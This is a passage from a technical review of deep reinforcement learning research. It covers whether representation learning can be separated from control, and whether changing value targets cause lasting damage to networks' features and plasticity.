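The right-hand side is negative whenever v changes any estimate. In the earlier example of instability, the agent trained only on the step from a state with feature 1 to a state with feature 2. If the second state leads back to the first and the agent trains on both transitions equally, the average of ab is 2v² and the average of a² is 2.5v². With γ = 0.9, the expression is 1.8v² − 2.5v² = −0.7v², so the errors now shrink.

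Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample also has fixed linear features, but the agent trains on all states equally often while the policy it evaluates goes straight to one of them. The weights grow without limit, even though weights of zero would give exactly the right values.

The guarantee also fails to hold while the features are being learned. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state example with a single adjustable parameter in which the estimates diverge even though the data are on-policy. The estimates are a nonlinear function of the parameter, so the same change in the parameter has different effects at different points in training, and the argument above no longer applies. Tang and Munos obtained a guarantee that holds while features are being learned, but only for reversible chains.

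Fixed features do not ensure accurate values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound allows the final error to be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any readout of those features could reach, which is ten times when γ = 0.9. The theorem also covers only evaluating one policy, and an agent learning to act keeps changing its policy.

### How much drift each kind of separation removes

A designer can separate the encoder from control to different degrees, which leave different kinds of drift in place.

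| How the encoder learns | Drift that reaches the encoder | Drift that reaches the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly, from the value or policy loss | Data and targets | Data, targets and features |
| During training, from another loss only | Data | Data, targets and features |
| In advance, then frozen | None | Data and targets |
| In advance, then fine-tuned on the agent's loss | Data and targets, from a better starting point | Data, targets and features |

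An encoder trained alongside the agent on a separate loss receives no gradient from the value targets, but the agent's policy still determines the encoder's training data. The separate loss can also have moving targets, for example if the encoder learns to predict its own future features.

A frozen encoder keeps each state's features fixed, but the feature covariance can still change because it is an average over the states the agent visits. Suppose a frozen encoder gives square s of the corridor the features (1, s). While the agent walks left, its data come equally from squares 1 and 2, and the average of s² is 2.5. Once it walks right, its data come equally from squares 2 to 5, and the average is 13.5. Saheb Pasand and colleagues' tracking theorem assumes a constant covariance, and this assumption therefore fails even for a frozen encoder.

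### Encoders that learn alongside the agent

Early attempts used *contrastive* losses, which train an encoder to recognise which observations belong together. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) cropped each observation in two ways and trained the encoder to match the two versions. They noted that, unlike in ordinary image pretraining, the images come from the agent's own experience and keep changing. CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of the best earlier pixel-based method on simulated control tasks after 100,000 steps, and 1.2 times on Atari. But its encoder learned from the value loss as well as the contrastive loss. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reported that performance fell when the encoder learned from the contrastive loss alone.

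Stooke and colleagues changed the matching task. In their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), the encoder has to match an observation with one from a few steps later in the same game. For each observation in a batch, the network gives every candidate a score, and the loss is

−log( exp(score of the true match) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates )

If there are four candidates and the network gives the true match a score of 2 and the others 0, it assigns the true match a probability of 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. The task doesn't require rewards or actions. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the later observation, much as a target network supplies value targets.

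On six simulated control tasks, agents with a fully detached ATC encoder scored about as well as or better than jointly trained agents. The encoder needed as many updates as the policy on five tasks and twice as many on the sixth, a running task called cheetah. The advantage was clearest where rewards were rare. In a laser-tag game, the jointly trained agent almost never scored a hit by chance and its score stayed at zero, while the agent with the ATC encoder improved.

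The detached encoder did less well on Atari, where it matched joint training in five of eight games but did markedly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. Yet when Stooke and colleagues trained an encoder with the same loss on recordings of partly trained agents and then froze it, the new agent matched joint training in Breakout, so the contrastive loss can produce adequate features for that game. The online encoder may have lacked data from competent play, or it may have needed more training, since the frozen encoder had trained to convergence. If the data made the difference, the frozen encoder's success depended on agents that had already learned some control.

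In one maze task, rewards also affected what the encoder learned, even though no gradient from the value loss reached it. The goal rarely appeared on screen, and the detached encoder at first did slightly worse than joint training. It did better once Stooke and colleagues made it train more often on stretches of play with larger rewards.

Detached encoders can also help when the agent doesn't see images. *For SALE* (2023) introduced TD7, an agent for simulated robots that receives joint positions and speeds directly. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TD7's two encoders. One turns the state into an embedding, and the other turns that embedding and an action into a second embedding. Their training loss is the squared difference between the second embedding and the embedding of the next state.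 The encoders thus learn to predict what an action does, and the value and policy losses don't update them.

An encoder could minimize this loss by mapping everything to zero. TD7 prevents that by dividing each state embedding by the average absolute value of its entries, so that (2, −4, 6) becomes (0.5, −1, 1.5). The encoder could still minimize the loss by mapping every state to the same nonzero vector.

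TD7 significantly outperformed the leading continuous-control methods of its time, early in training and at the end. But it also combines several other improvements, including saved checkpoints of the policy, so its scores don't isolate the benefit of detaching the encoders. The separation is also only partial, because the value network receives the raw state and action alongside the embeddings and can build its own features from them. The larger input introduced a new instability, since the value network could make wild estimates for unfamiliar combinations of inputs. *For SALE* limits the targets to the range of values already seen to prevent this.

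### Features from shorter horizons

A detached encoder can also learn from rewards. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) starts from the observation that the discount factor determines both how much the agent cares about later rewards and how strongly a change in a distant value estimate affects the current target. A change k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ in the target. At 32 steps, that factor is 21 times smaller for γ = 0.9 than for γ = 0.99. A smaller discount factor therefore gives steadier targets, but an agent that acts on the resulting values is short-sighted.

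The method trains four value networks on the same experience, with discount factors of 0.75, 0.917, 0.971 and 0.99. These correspond to horizons of about 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. At each layer, a network adds the activations of the network with the next shorter horizon to its own. Gradients do not flow back through these connections, so each network learns only from its own value loss. The agent acts only on the values from the 0.99 network, so the other networks do not change its goal.

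The baseline was the enlarged version of PQN from Creus Castanyer and colleagues. On 57 Atari games with four runs each, Short-to-Long improved the final score on 40. The mean score rose from 0.932 to 1.065, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. Removing parts of the method lowered the mean as follows:

| Change to the method | Change in mean final score |
|---|---|
| Gradients flow back into the shorter-horizon networks | −0.097 |
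| No transfer of features | −0.101 |
| All four discount factors at 0.99 | −0.060 |
| Shorter-horizon networks frozen at their random initial weights | −0.097 |
| A single PQN network with as many parameters | −0.126 |

The first row is direct evidence for cutting gradients. Che and colleagues repeated that comparison with a simpler two-network version on the 52 games they had not used for development, and the detached version learned better on 42 of them. They argue that this happens because long-horizon values are larger, so errors in them dominate any features shared with short-horizon values. In a simplified model with one shared feature direction, the largest stable learning rate for the features is 11.6 times smaller for γ = 0.99 than for γ = 0.9.

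Another comparison suggests that separation plays a smaller role. Che and colleagues trained a single network with four outputs, one for each discount factor, and widened it until it had as many parameters as the four networks combined. It scored 1.029. The single network therefore achieved about 0.096 of the 0.133 gain over the baseline without separating any features, just by predicting values over several horizons. Separation adds the remaining 0.036.

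Che and colleagues also confirmed that, in all 64 pairs of runs, the targets of the shorter-horizon networks moved less than they would have with γ = 0.99. Some of this difference was bound to occur, because a lower γ makes values smaller and leaves them less room to move. If every step gives a reward of 1, values reach 4 at γ = 0.75 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The researchers divided the drift by the spread of each network's targets at the start of training, but that doesn't correct for how much the values grow later.

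Separation took time to improve performance on simulated walking and running tasks. Short-to-Long finished ahead in 465 of 720 matched pairs of runs, but on average it was behind during the first half of training. Che and colleagues suggest that the shorter-horizon features have to develop before they help.

Short-to-Long separates the features from the final network's loss, but not from value learning. The shorter-horizon networks learn from the game's rewards, bootstrap from their own estimates and train on data that the final network's policy collects. Their random initial features were of little use. The experiment supports choosing which value loss shapes the features, but provides little evidence about features learned without a value loss.

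### Keeping policy gradients out of a pretrained network

Policy losses can damage features for a reason unrelated to moving value targets. In *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose experiments. In one task, an agent takes 30 noisy measurements to locate two hidden sources on a plane. Their method, POLAR, starts with a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. A small policy network on top learns which measurement to take next. The policy loss updates only the small network, while the pretrained network continues to learn from a supervised prediction loss.

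When Huang and colleagues also trained the pretrained network with policy gradients, performance dropped severely. They attribute this to the high variance of policy gradients, which can overwrite what the network learned from pretraining and the steadier prediction loss. Freezing the pretrained network avoided the damage, but the agent did clearly worse than when the prediction loss alone kept adapting the network to the task.

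POLAR's main experiments set γ to zero and use no value network, so the policy learns each choice only from its immediate benefit, without bootstrapping. The results show that a noisy policy loss can harm features, at least when the features were already good, but they can't show that moving value targets do.

### Frozen encoders in a fixed environment

Freezing removes all drift from the encoder, but a frozen encoder can't correct whatever pretraining missed. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) pretrained an encoder on recorded transitions without rewards. The encoder learns features that a predictor can use to estimate which features the agent will encounter later under many different policies. An extra penalty pushes the features towards equal variance in every direction, which is close to the isotropy that Saheb Pasand and colleagues recommend. Features can therefore be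 shaped deliberately even when they are learned apart from rewards.

Bagatella and colleagues then gave the agent a reward and trained it further from pixels in four simulated settings, with the encoder either frozen or trainable. Fine-tuning the whole agent was much faster than learning from scratch and reached the same final performance. Learning was often fast with a frozen encoder too. In each setting, they used the tasks where the pretrained policy had fallen furthest short. This tested the policy more severely than the encoder, which had trained on data from the same simulated bodies.

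General-purpose vision models have a weaker record. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) replaced the image encoder of DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. The replacements were DINOv2 and CLIP, two networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of images. The paper compared freezing them, fine-tuning the last quarter of their layers and fine-tuning all their layers. The baseline was DreamerV3's usual encoder, trained from scratch.

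Pretraining did not speed up learning in either of the two tasks, which were picking up objects from a table and driving on a highway. On the table task, the encoder trained from scratch had the highest final return, and the pretrained encoders did better the more they were fine-tuned. On the highway, fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 did best and frozen CLIP did much worse than everything else, perhaps because its features contain too little detail about where things are.

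These results agree with a study by Schneider and colleagues from the same year, which Jones and colleagues set out to extend. Schneider and colleagues found that frozen vision models did not speed up model-based learning or help with new object positions and colours. They blamed the fixed features for making rewards harder to predict. The two studies differ on larger visual changes. When Jones and colleagues replaced the table's texture, the agent trained from scratch did worse than random play, while the best partly fine-tuned agent lost 28 per cent of its return. In fog and darkness on the highway, the agent trained from scratch lost 87 per cent and the one with frozen DINOv2 lost 33 per cent.

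That benefit applies when an environment's appearance changes after training. In an unchanged environment, where the only drift comes from the agent's own learning, freezing the encoder brought no gain in speed and sometimes reduced performance. This suggests that drift in the features was not a major obstacle for DreamerV3. But DreamerV3 trains its encoder mainly to predict images and rewards, not values, so value targets already had fairly little influence on its features.

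### What the encoder has to know about control

Pretrained features may also fail because they leave out what the value network needs. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong et al., 2026) compared several kinds of pretraining on 18 simulated robot tasks, where each agent started from a pretrained encoder and kept learning online. With the off-policy algorithm EXPO, encoders pretrained on general images, on imitating demonstrations or on ordering video frames in time did no better on average than encoders with random initial weights.

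Their own method pretrains the encoder on successful demonstrations with a value loss and a second loss that ranks good actions above others. It raised the average success rate from 90.6 to 97.8 per cent on three tasks and from 79.1 to 90.5 per cent on the other fifteen. It also matched the success rates of random initialisation in about half as many steps.

The second loss matters because a value loss alone can teach the encoder very little. In a successful demonstration, the position of the robot's arm indicates how far the task has progressed, so the value network can ignore the camera. Hung and colleagues tested this by swapping either the arm position or the image for one from another moment and measuring how closely the value estimate followed the swapped input. A score of 1 means it followed completely. One ordinary value network scored 0.90 for the arm and 0.09 for the image. With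 the ranking loss, the scores were 0.35 and 0.53.

The pretrained values were of little use online because they became outdated as the policy improved, but features that track progress and distinguish actions stayed useful. This supports the view that features can be learned before control, since value learning on old data produced features that remained useful after the targets changed. It also counts against learning features without any information about control. Transferring only the image encoder, without the first layer that combines the image with the action, reduced the success rate to that of random initialisation on the three tasks tested.

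With PPO, by contrast, every kind of pretraining beat random initialisation on those three tasks, with average success rates between 89.6 and 96.8 per cent compared with 86.4. Nearly all of the difference came from one task, on which the three randomly initialised runs varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain. PPO may have behaved differently because its value network doesn't take actions as input, and so has less need for features that distinguish them.

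Features learned without the reward also have a theoretical limit. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) studies forward-backward learning, which pretrains features and a family of policies that together should suit any later reward. The paper proves that an exact solution needs at least as many features as there are pairs of states and actions. In the corridor that means ten features, the same as the number of entries in the table that the network was supposed to replace. With fewer features, the errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. A compact encoder therefore has to suit some tasks better than others, and the designer needs some idea of which tasks matter.

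Forward-backward learning also contains a feedback loop, although it uses neither rewards nor live data. Its features predict where each policy leads, and each policy uses those features to pick its actions. Zheng and colleagues found that this circularity prevents the usual convergence proof from working. They removed it by learning features only for the policy that had collected the data, and then improving on that policy once. Errors became about 100,000 times smaller in small test problems, and performance without further training rose by 24 per cent on average across ten sets of control tasks. The original method already learned its features without rewards, so the improvement came from separating them from a changing policy.

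### A separate critic still affects the data

Parts of an agent can have separate features and still affect each other through the agent's data. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examined agents such as PPO that have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values. The two can share features or have separate networks.

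They argue that the actor and the critic need different features, using the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only features that distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic has to predict the total reward still to come, which depends, for example, on how many parts are left, and knowing that number doesn't help the actor tell whether the current part is faulty. A small shared network may not have the capacity to represent both sets of features.

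On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the actor and critic specialised when they had separate networks. Compared with shared features, the actor's features held 23 per cent more information about which action the agent had taken and 20 per cent less about which level it was playing. The critic's features held 35 per cent more information about the level and 48 per cent less about the action. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

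After separation, the actor's features unexpectedly held 37 per cent more information about state values, although nothing trained the actor to predict them. The networks had separate optimisers, so the critic could influence the actor only through the *advantage*, the estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic had predicted. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor had learned to extract more value information from its observations, or whether the critic had steered it towards observations that contained more.

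To decide between these explanations, they measured what share of the information in the observations the features captured. Suppose the observations hold 1 unit of information about values and the features capture 0.5. If the agent starts visiting places where the observations hold 1.4 units and the features capture 0.7, the features hold 40 per cent more information, but the share is still one half. In the experiments with PPO, the information in the observations rose while the share did not change significantly, so the critic was changing which data the agent collected.

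Extra losses that changed the critic's features often biased the data in the same way, which generally made performance worse. One such loss, which arranges the critic's features according to differences in value, lowered scores when applied to the critic alone. It raised scores sharply when combined with an extra loss on the actor that had no effect by itself. A designer who evaluates the actor's and critic's features separately would miss this interaction.

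### What "inseparable" can still mean

The claim that representation learning and control are inseparable is false if it means that the value or policy loss has to train every layer. ATC's detached encoders matched joint training on all six simulated control tasks, and both Short-to-Long and POLAR got worse when gradients crossed the boundary between their parts. A weaker claim, that the agent's final features have to be learned through control, is still open. In ATC, the layers above the encoder learned from rewards, so the features just before the readout were learned through control even though most of the image processing was not.

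The dependence through data is harder to remove. An online encoder learns from whatever states the policy visits, and Garcin and colleagues showed that the critic's features influence those visits even without shared weights. Pretraining moves this dependence earlier but doesn't always remove it. Stooke and colleagues trained their frozen Atari encoders on recordings of partly trained agents, and Hung and colleagues used successful demonstrations, so in both cases people or agents had already solved part of the control problem. Reward-free pretraining like Bagatella and colleagues' comes closer to independence, provided the recorded data cover the states a good policy will need.

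An experiment could separate the two kinds of dependence. Two agents would use the same detached loss, but one encoder would train on its own agent's data and the other on a recording of a different agent's whole training run. Both encoders would train on data from a policy that improves over time, but only the first encoder's features would affect the data it trains on. If the two agents performed equally well, this feedback would matter little, and a designer could treat the encoder as a separate component that needs good data. If the second agent performed worse, features and control would be linked through the data, and stopping gradients could not separate them.

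## Whether a history of changing targets does lasting damage

The rival views differ on what happens once a network's targets stop moving. If drift is harmless to a trainable network, the network should soon learn whatever features the final targets require. If drift damages the features themselves, the damage should persist after the drift ends. A fair test trains a network that has been through drift and a fresh one on the same final data and targets, then compares them.

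The older network may fit its training data more slowly, or it may fit the data just as well but make worse predictions on inputs it has not seen, which is a failure of *generalisation*. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) notes that researchers use the word "plasticity" for both the ability to fit new data and the ability to generalise, but reserves it for the first. An agent needs both abilities because it has to fit new targets and estimate values in states it has never visited.

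### Good training accuracy, worse test accuracy

In *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data. They altered the training data during the first 1,000 epochs and used the unaltered data for the remaining 1,500. In one condition, every label started out wrong, and they corrected a fixed number after each epoch. In a second, they also redrew the remaining wrong labels every epoch. In a third, the labels were always right, but training began with a small part of the dataset, and they added images after each epoch.

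| First 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks ended up fitting the training images almost perfectly, but those with an altered early phase generalised worse, making more mistakes on new images. Large targets or abrupt changes in them can't easily explain this result, because class labels never grow and, in the condition with fixed wrong labels, only about 50 of the 50,000 labels changed per epoch.

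The growing dataset did the most damage, even though its labels never changed. Its counterpart in deep RL is data drift, so only the two conditions with wrong labels are evidence about changing targets.

Gradual change does not always have this effect. Liu and Mou trained a small language model on a series of letter ciphers and tested it on text it had not seen. After 50 sudden changes of cipher, its score for overlap with the correct text had fallen to 20 per cent, but the score stayed high when they mixed in examples of each new cipher gradually. The results may differ because each cipher has a pattern to learn, while a network can do little but memorise random wrong labels.

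#### Old features that are almost good enough

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features, which they call *legacy features*, if they are useful for the new data, even when better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed share of altered examples, and then for 800 epochs on the ordinary data. After the first phase, they froze the features, fitted a new final layer to the ordinary data, and used its test accuracy to measure how useful the features already were.

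Almost useless features, with an accuracy of about 30 per cent, hardly affected the final result, while features with an accuracy of about 60 per cent lowered it markedly. If the first phase had done harm by killing units, the networks trained on the most corrupted data should have suffered most. But they recovered well, so dead units were probably not the main cause.

The networks with half-useful old features also ended with a higher effective rank than the others, meaning that their features varied along more directions. Igl and colleagues had predicted this, because a network needs more features to tell images apart when each feature generalises poorly. Higher effective rank went with worse generalisation here, whereas the concern about collapsing features would suggest the opposite.

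#### Iterated Relearning

Since the damaged networks still gave the right answers on their training data, Igl and colleagues used those answers to train new networks. In the image experiment, a new network that learned only from a damaged network's predictions matched the test accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way. The damaged networks labelled about 99.8 per cent of the training images correctly, so the new network was in effect training from scratch on clean data.

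An RL agent has no fixed dataset on which to start again, so Igl and colleagues devised *Iterated Relearning*, or ITER:

1. Train the agent with PPO for a while.
2. Create a student network with random weights, and train it to match the agent's action probabilities and value estimates on the data the agent is collecting.
3. Reduce the weight on imitation to zero, so that the student comes to learn from the ordinary PPO losses alone.
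4. Replace the agent's network with the student and repeat.

The agent keeps changing while the student learns from it, but much less than it did over the whole of training, so the student is exposed to less drift than the agent was.

ITER improved PPO in a game where the agent crosses up to four randomly arranged rooms, and the gain was larger with more rooms. On six Procgen games, agents trained on 500 levels and then played new ones. ITER raised the average score on the new levels, even though all the agents already used weight decay. In *Climber*, it improved scores on new levels but not on training levels, as expected if old features harm only generalisation. In *BigFish*, it improved both.

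The gains may not come entirely from reduced drift. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that training a fresh network to imitate one of the same design can raise test accuracy even when the data never changed.

### Slower fitting

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the other kind of harm. They define a network's *target-fitting capacity* as

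average over target functions f and inputs x of ( g(x; θ′) − f(x) )²

Here g is the network's output, and θ′ is the weights it reaches after a fixed amount of training on f, starting from its current weights. Despite the name, the measure is an error, so a higher number means a less capable network. The target functions have to be independent of the network being tested. Otherwise, a network that could only output zero would have zero error in a game where the agent had not yet found a reward.

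In one experiment, a network learned 30 random functions of 1,000 MNIST images, one after another. Each function was the output of another network with new random weights. The error left after training on each function rose as the network went through more of them, and it rose most in small networks.

Networks with about a million weights (a thousand per image) fitted later functions better than earlier ones. A history of changing targets can therefore help a network that is large enough for its task. The size needed depends on the task, since some of the larger networks lost capacity when the functions were less smooth.

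An Atari agent trains on far more than 1,000 different screens, so it isn't obvious whether its network is large in this sense. Lyle and colleagues tested this with three value-learning agents: DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN, which predicts many quantiles of the return for each action. They saved each agent's network every million frames, then trained each saved network to fit new random functions of screens from the agent's replay buffer. On average, later networks were modestly worse at this in most of the games. Part of the decline may have come from the screens, which can become more varied as an agent plays better.

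#### Dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN agent with four times the usual number of updates per step, which left many of its neurons dormant. They then trained this network and a randomly initialised one to reproduce the outputs of another agent that played well. The fresh network improved throughout, but the old one got worse as training went on, and its number of dormant neurons kept rising even though its target was now fixed.

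This is the clearest evidence that an agent's network can still fit more slowly on a later problem whose target is fixed. It is less clear whether moving targets caused the damage. Sokar and colleagues' offline experiment supports that explanation, because dormancy rose with the usual bootstrapped targets and fell with fixed random ones. But bootstrapped targets can also grow during training, so the comparison didn't hold target size constant.

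Dormant neurons rarely recover by themselves. When Sokar and colleagues removed every neuron that became dormant during training, the agent performed just as well as before, so those neurons were not contributing and would not have started to soon. Their method, ReDo, gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first. With ReDo, DQN could make more updates per step without the usual collapse in performance.

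### Labels that never settle

The tests by Igl and colleagues and by Sokar and colleagues include a phase with fixed targets. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* instead compares CIFAR-10 training with fixed labels to training with labels shuffled every 20 epochs. With fixed labels, the loss fell smoothly, few neurons were dormant and the effective rank rose. With shuffled labels, the loss oscillated, more neurons became dormant and the effective rank fell. This harm appeared while the targets were still changing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it would have lasted.

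A *simplicial embedding*, the proposed remedy, divides the features into groups and applies a softmax to each group. The softmax makes every feature positive and makes each group sum to 1:

new feature = exp(feature / τ) / sum of exp(feature / τ) over the group

For example, with τ = 1, a group with the values (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). A smaller τ makes the largest value more dominant. Unlike SIGReg, this method changes the network's architecture and adds no term to the loss.

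On the shuffled images, simplicial embeddings reduced dormancy and kept the rank higher. The paper attributes this partly to the fixed sum, which prevents the features from shrinking to zero. But a group that output (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every image would also sum to 1 and carry no information. The competition between features within each group must therefore also contribute.

The method also helped RL agents learn faster and reach higher returns. It improved FastTD3 and FastSAC, two actor-critic algorithms built for many parallel simulations, on simulated humanoid tasks, and it improved PPO on robot control and a set of 28 Atari games.

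These gains probably don't come from repairing the damage done by moving value targets. In FastTD3, the embeddings helped the actor more than the critic, although the critic is the network that fits bootstrapped targets. They also gave no consistent gain in PQN, which depends heavily on bootstrapping. SIGReg, by contrast, gave much larger gains in PQN than in PPO. Much of the improvement also came early in training, before the agents had accumulated a long history of old targets.

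### Features that vanish when rewards are rare

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney found the most severe damage in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. To detect it, they counted the directions in which the features' typical size exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.01. This count, the *feature rank*, falls to zero if all the features shrink towards zero at the same rate, whereas the effective rank stays the same.

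In these games, some agents' feature rank fell almost to zero, most sharply in QR-DQN. The gradient rule for features explains why. While an agent finds no rewards, the correct value of every state and action is zero, and each output shrinks the features along its own readout weights. Suppose a state has features (3, 2). An output with weights (1, 0) pushes them towards (0, 2), where its prediction is zero. A second output with weights (0, 1) then pushes them towards (0, 0). An agent with many outputs, such as QR-DQN, can lose every feature direction this way.

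Lyle and colleagues prove that, without rewards, the features of every state shrink to zero in a simplified agent with infinitely many outputs and fixed readout weights. When this happens in a real network, units can get stuck at zero.

This collapse happens because the targets contain no information, not because they change. In a game without rewards, the targets soon settle at zero and stay there. The damage becomes a problem when a reward finally appears and the network has to tell states apart, but it isn't always permanent. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent's features collapsed and later recovered, and the agent then learned the game.

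#### Initial Feature Regularization

To prevent the collapse, Lyle and colleagues introduced *Initial Feature Regularization*, or InFeR. They add k extra linear outputs gᵢ to the features and record what these would produce with the network's initial weights θ₀. The added loss is

average over x in the buffer of Σ ( gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀) )²

The experiments used ten extra outputs and β = 100, so an extra output that starts at 0.02 for some screen has a target of 2 for that screen throughout training. The network therefore has some fixed targets that differ between screens.

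In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a double DQN agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions scored nothing without InFeR. With it, the agent overtook the standard Rainbow agent in the last 40 million frames of training. InFeR also gave Rainbow a net improvement across 57 Atari games, mostly in games where Rainbow played worse than humans.

In other games, including *Asteroids* and *James Bond*, InFeR slowed learning. Lyle and colleagues suspected that the extra targets were using up capacity that the network needed for values. Consistent with this, doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced InFeR's disadvantage and in some games reversed it. Giving Rainbow fixed random features alongside its learned ones did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the whole network learns, not by supplying useful random features to the readout.

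### Early experience and runaway values

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that agents overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. In one experiment, they trained a SAC agent on a four-legged running task with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same algorithm and random weights. The new agent improved rapidly, so the data were good enough to learn from and the problem was in the first agent's weights.

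As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. This raised SAC's interquartile mean return on simulated control tasks from 501 to 656.

They also tested an extreme case, in which an agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 transitions before continuing normally. It had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated this on a simpler task with 1,000 initial transitions and found recovery slow but possible. The value estimates had grown enormously during the initial updates, even for the transitions in the buffer. Overfitting alone would have made the estimates for those transitions accurate.

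When Hussing and colleagues divided each feature vector in the critic by its length, its value estimates no longer exploded, and the agent began learning as soon as new data arrived. Much of the apparent damage was therefore a delay while agents unlearned huge estimates. Some of the unmodified agents had a different problem: their estimates fell abruptly from very high to very low, and their features collapsed into a few directions. Only some of these agents recovered when they received new data.

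Resets work whatever is wrong with the old weights, so their success is poor evidence about the cause. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid the temporary drop in performance after a reset by using two networks that share a replay buffer. One acts while the other trains in the background. At fixed intervals, the acting network gets new random weights and the two swap roles. Across four control tasks and two update rates, the area under the learning curve was on average about 38 per cent larger than SAC's. This gain could come from faster fitting, better generalisation or the removal of inflated values.

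### Recovery through a higher learning rate

If old features do harm because the network never replaces them, making the network replace them should undo the harm without a reset. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. They propose that the process that replaces memorising features in grokking can also replace features left over from earlier data.

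The first task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117, so 100 and 30 give 13. The network trained on a fifth of all pairs and usually fitted them within about 1,000 steps, but it could keep failing on the other pairs for far longer. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 made it generalise, even after several hundred thousand steps at a rate that was too low, but raising it to only 0.001 did not.

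The effective learning rate falls as the weights grow, so Lyle and colleagues hold the weights at their original norm. They also raise the learning rate again when the data change, which they call *re-warming*.

They then trained networks on part of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and on all of it for another 70. With re-warming and fixed-length weights, the final test accuracy was the same whether the first phase had used 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images. Re-warming was less effective when the weights could grow.

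This result weakens Igl and colleagues' conclusion that early drift permanently affects the features. Their most damaging condition, a growing dataset, was similar to the problem Lyle and colleagues studied, but Igl and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.0003 throughout. The damage may have lasted through 1,500 epochs of ordinary training because the steps were too small to replace the old features. Lyle and colleagues did not repeat the conditions with wrong labels, so damage from wrong labels may be harder to undo.

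On Atari, Rainbow agents with few updates per step recovered faster from re-warming the learning rate than from resets, and they usually ended with a higher score. But their final score was about the same however many times the learning rate rose and fell, even when it only fell once. Old features therefore probably did not limit these agents' scores.

DQN with more updates per step benefited more from repeatedly re-warming the learning rate, but its training became unstable in some games. Performance improved consistently when Lyle and colleagues re-warmed the rate ten times early in training and then kept it low. A high learning rate can remove old features, but in deep RL it also makes bootstrapped estimates less stable.

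### Measuring the damage inside agents

The evidence for worse generalisation comes mainly from image classification, where the experimenters controlled the size and speed of the changes. The evidence for slower fitting includes RL agents, but the size of their targets and the speed of change varied along with the number of targets. To settle whether the history itself does harm, researchers would need to measure both kinds of damage in RL agents while holding target size and speed of change fixed.

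Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to such a measurement. They periodically test the networks of SAC agents during training by asking them to fit small random changes to their own predictions. For each input x, the test target is

y = f(x) + sin(ε)

where f(x) is the network's current prediction and ε is a random number between 0 and 2π. The average of sin² is one half, so the error at the start of the test is about 0.5 however large the predictions have become. Plasticity is the share of this error that the network removes in a fixed number of steps. A network that reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8.

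In one study, agents trained on three simulated control tasks with random noise added to the observations or actions. On the two harder tasks with strong observation noise, plasticity fell most at the very start of training. When the networks were reset every 200,000 steps, plasticity fell again after each reset, but by less each time.

This pattern hints that the narrow data available early in training may do more harm than the moving targets. After each reset, the network's value estimates start near zero, so its bootstrapped targets climb through a new series of values. If the number or size of these changes caused the damage, later resets should lead to losses about as large as the first. The replay buffer, however, contains more varied data at each reset.

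The test controls the size of the targets while it measures plasticity, but not during the earlier training. On the four-legged running task with strong noise, the standard agent's value estimates exploded, so large targets could have caused its loss of plasticity. On the humanoid walking task, plasticity fell even though the estimates did not explode. The test also measures only fitting, because it does not check predictions on inputs outside the training batches.

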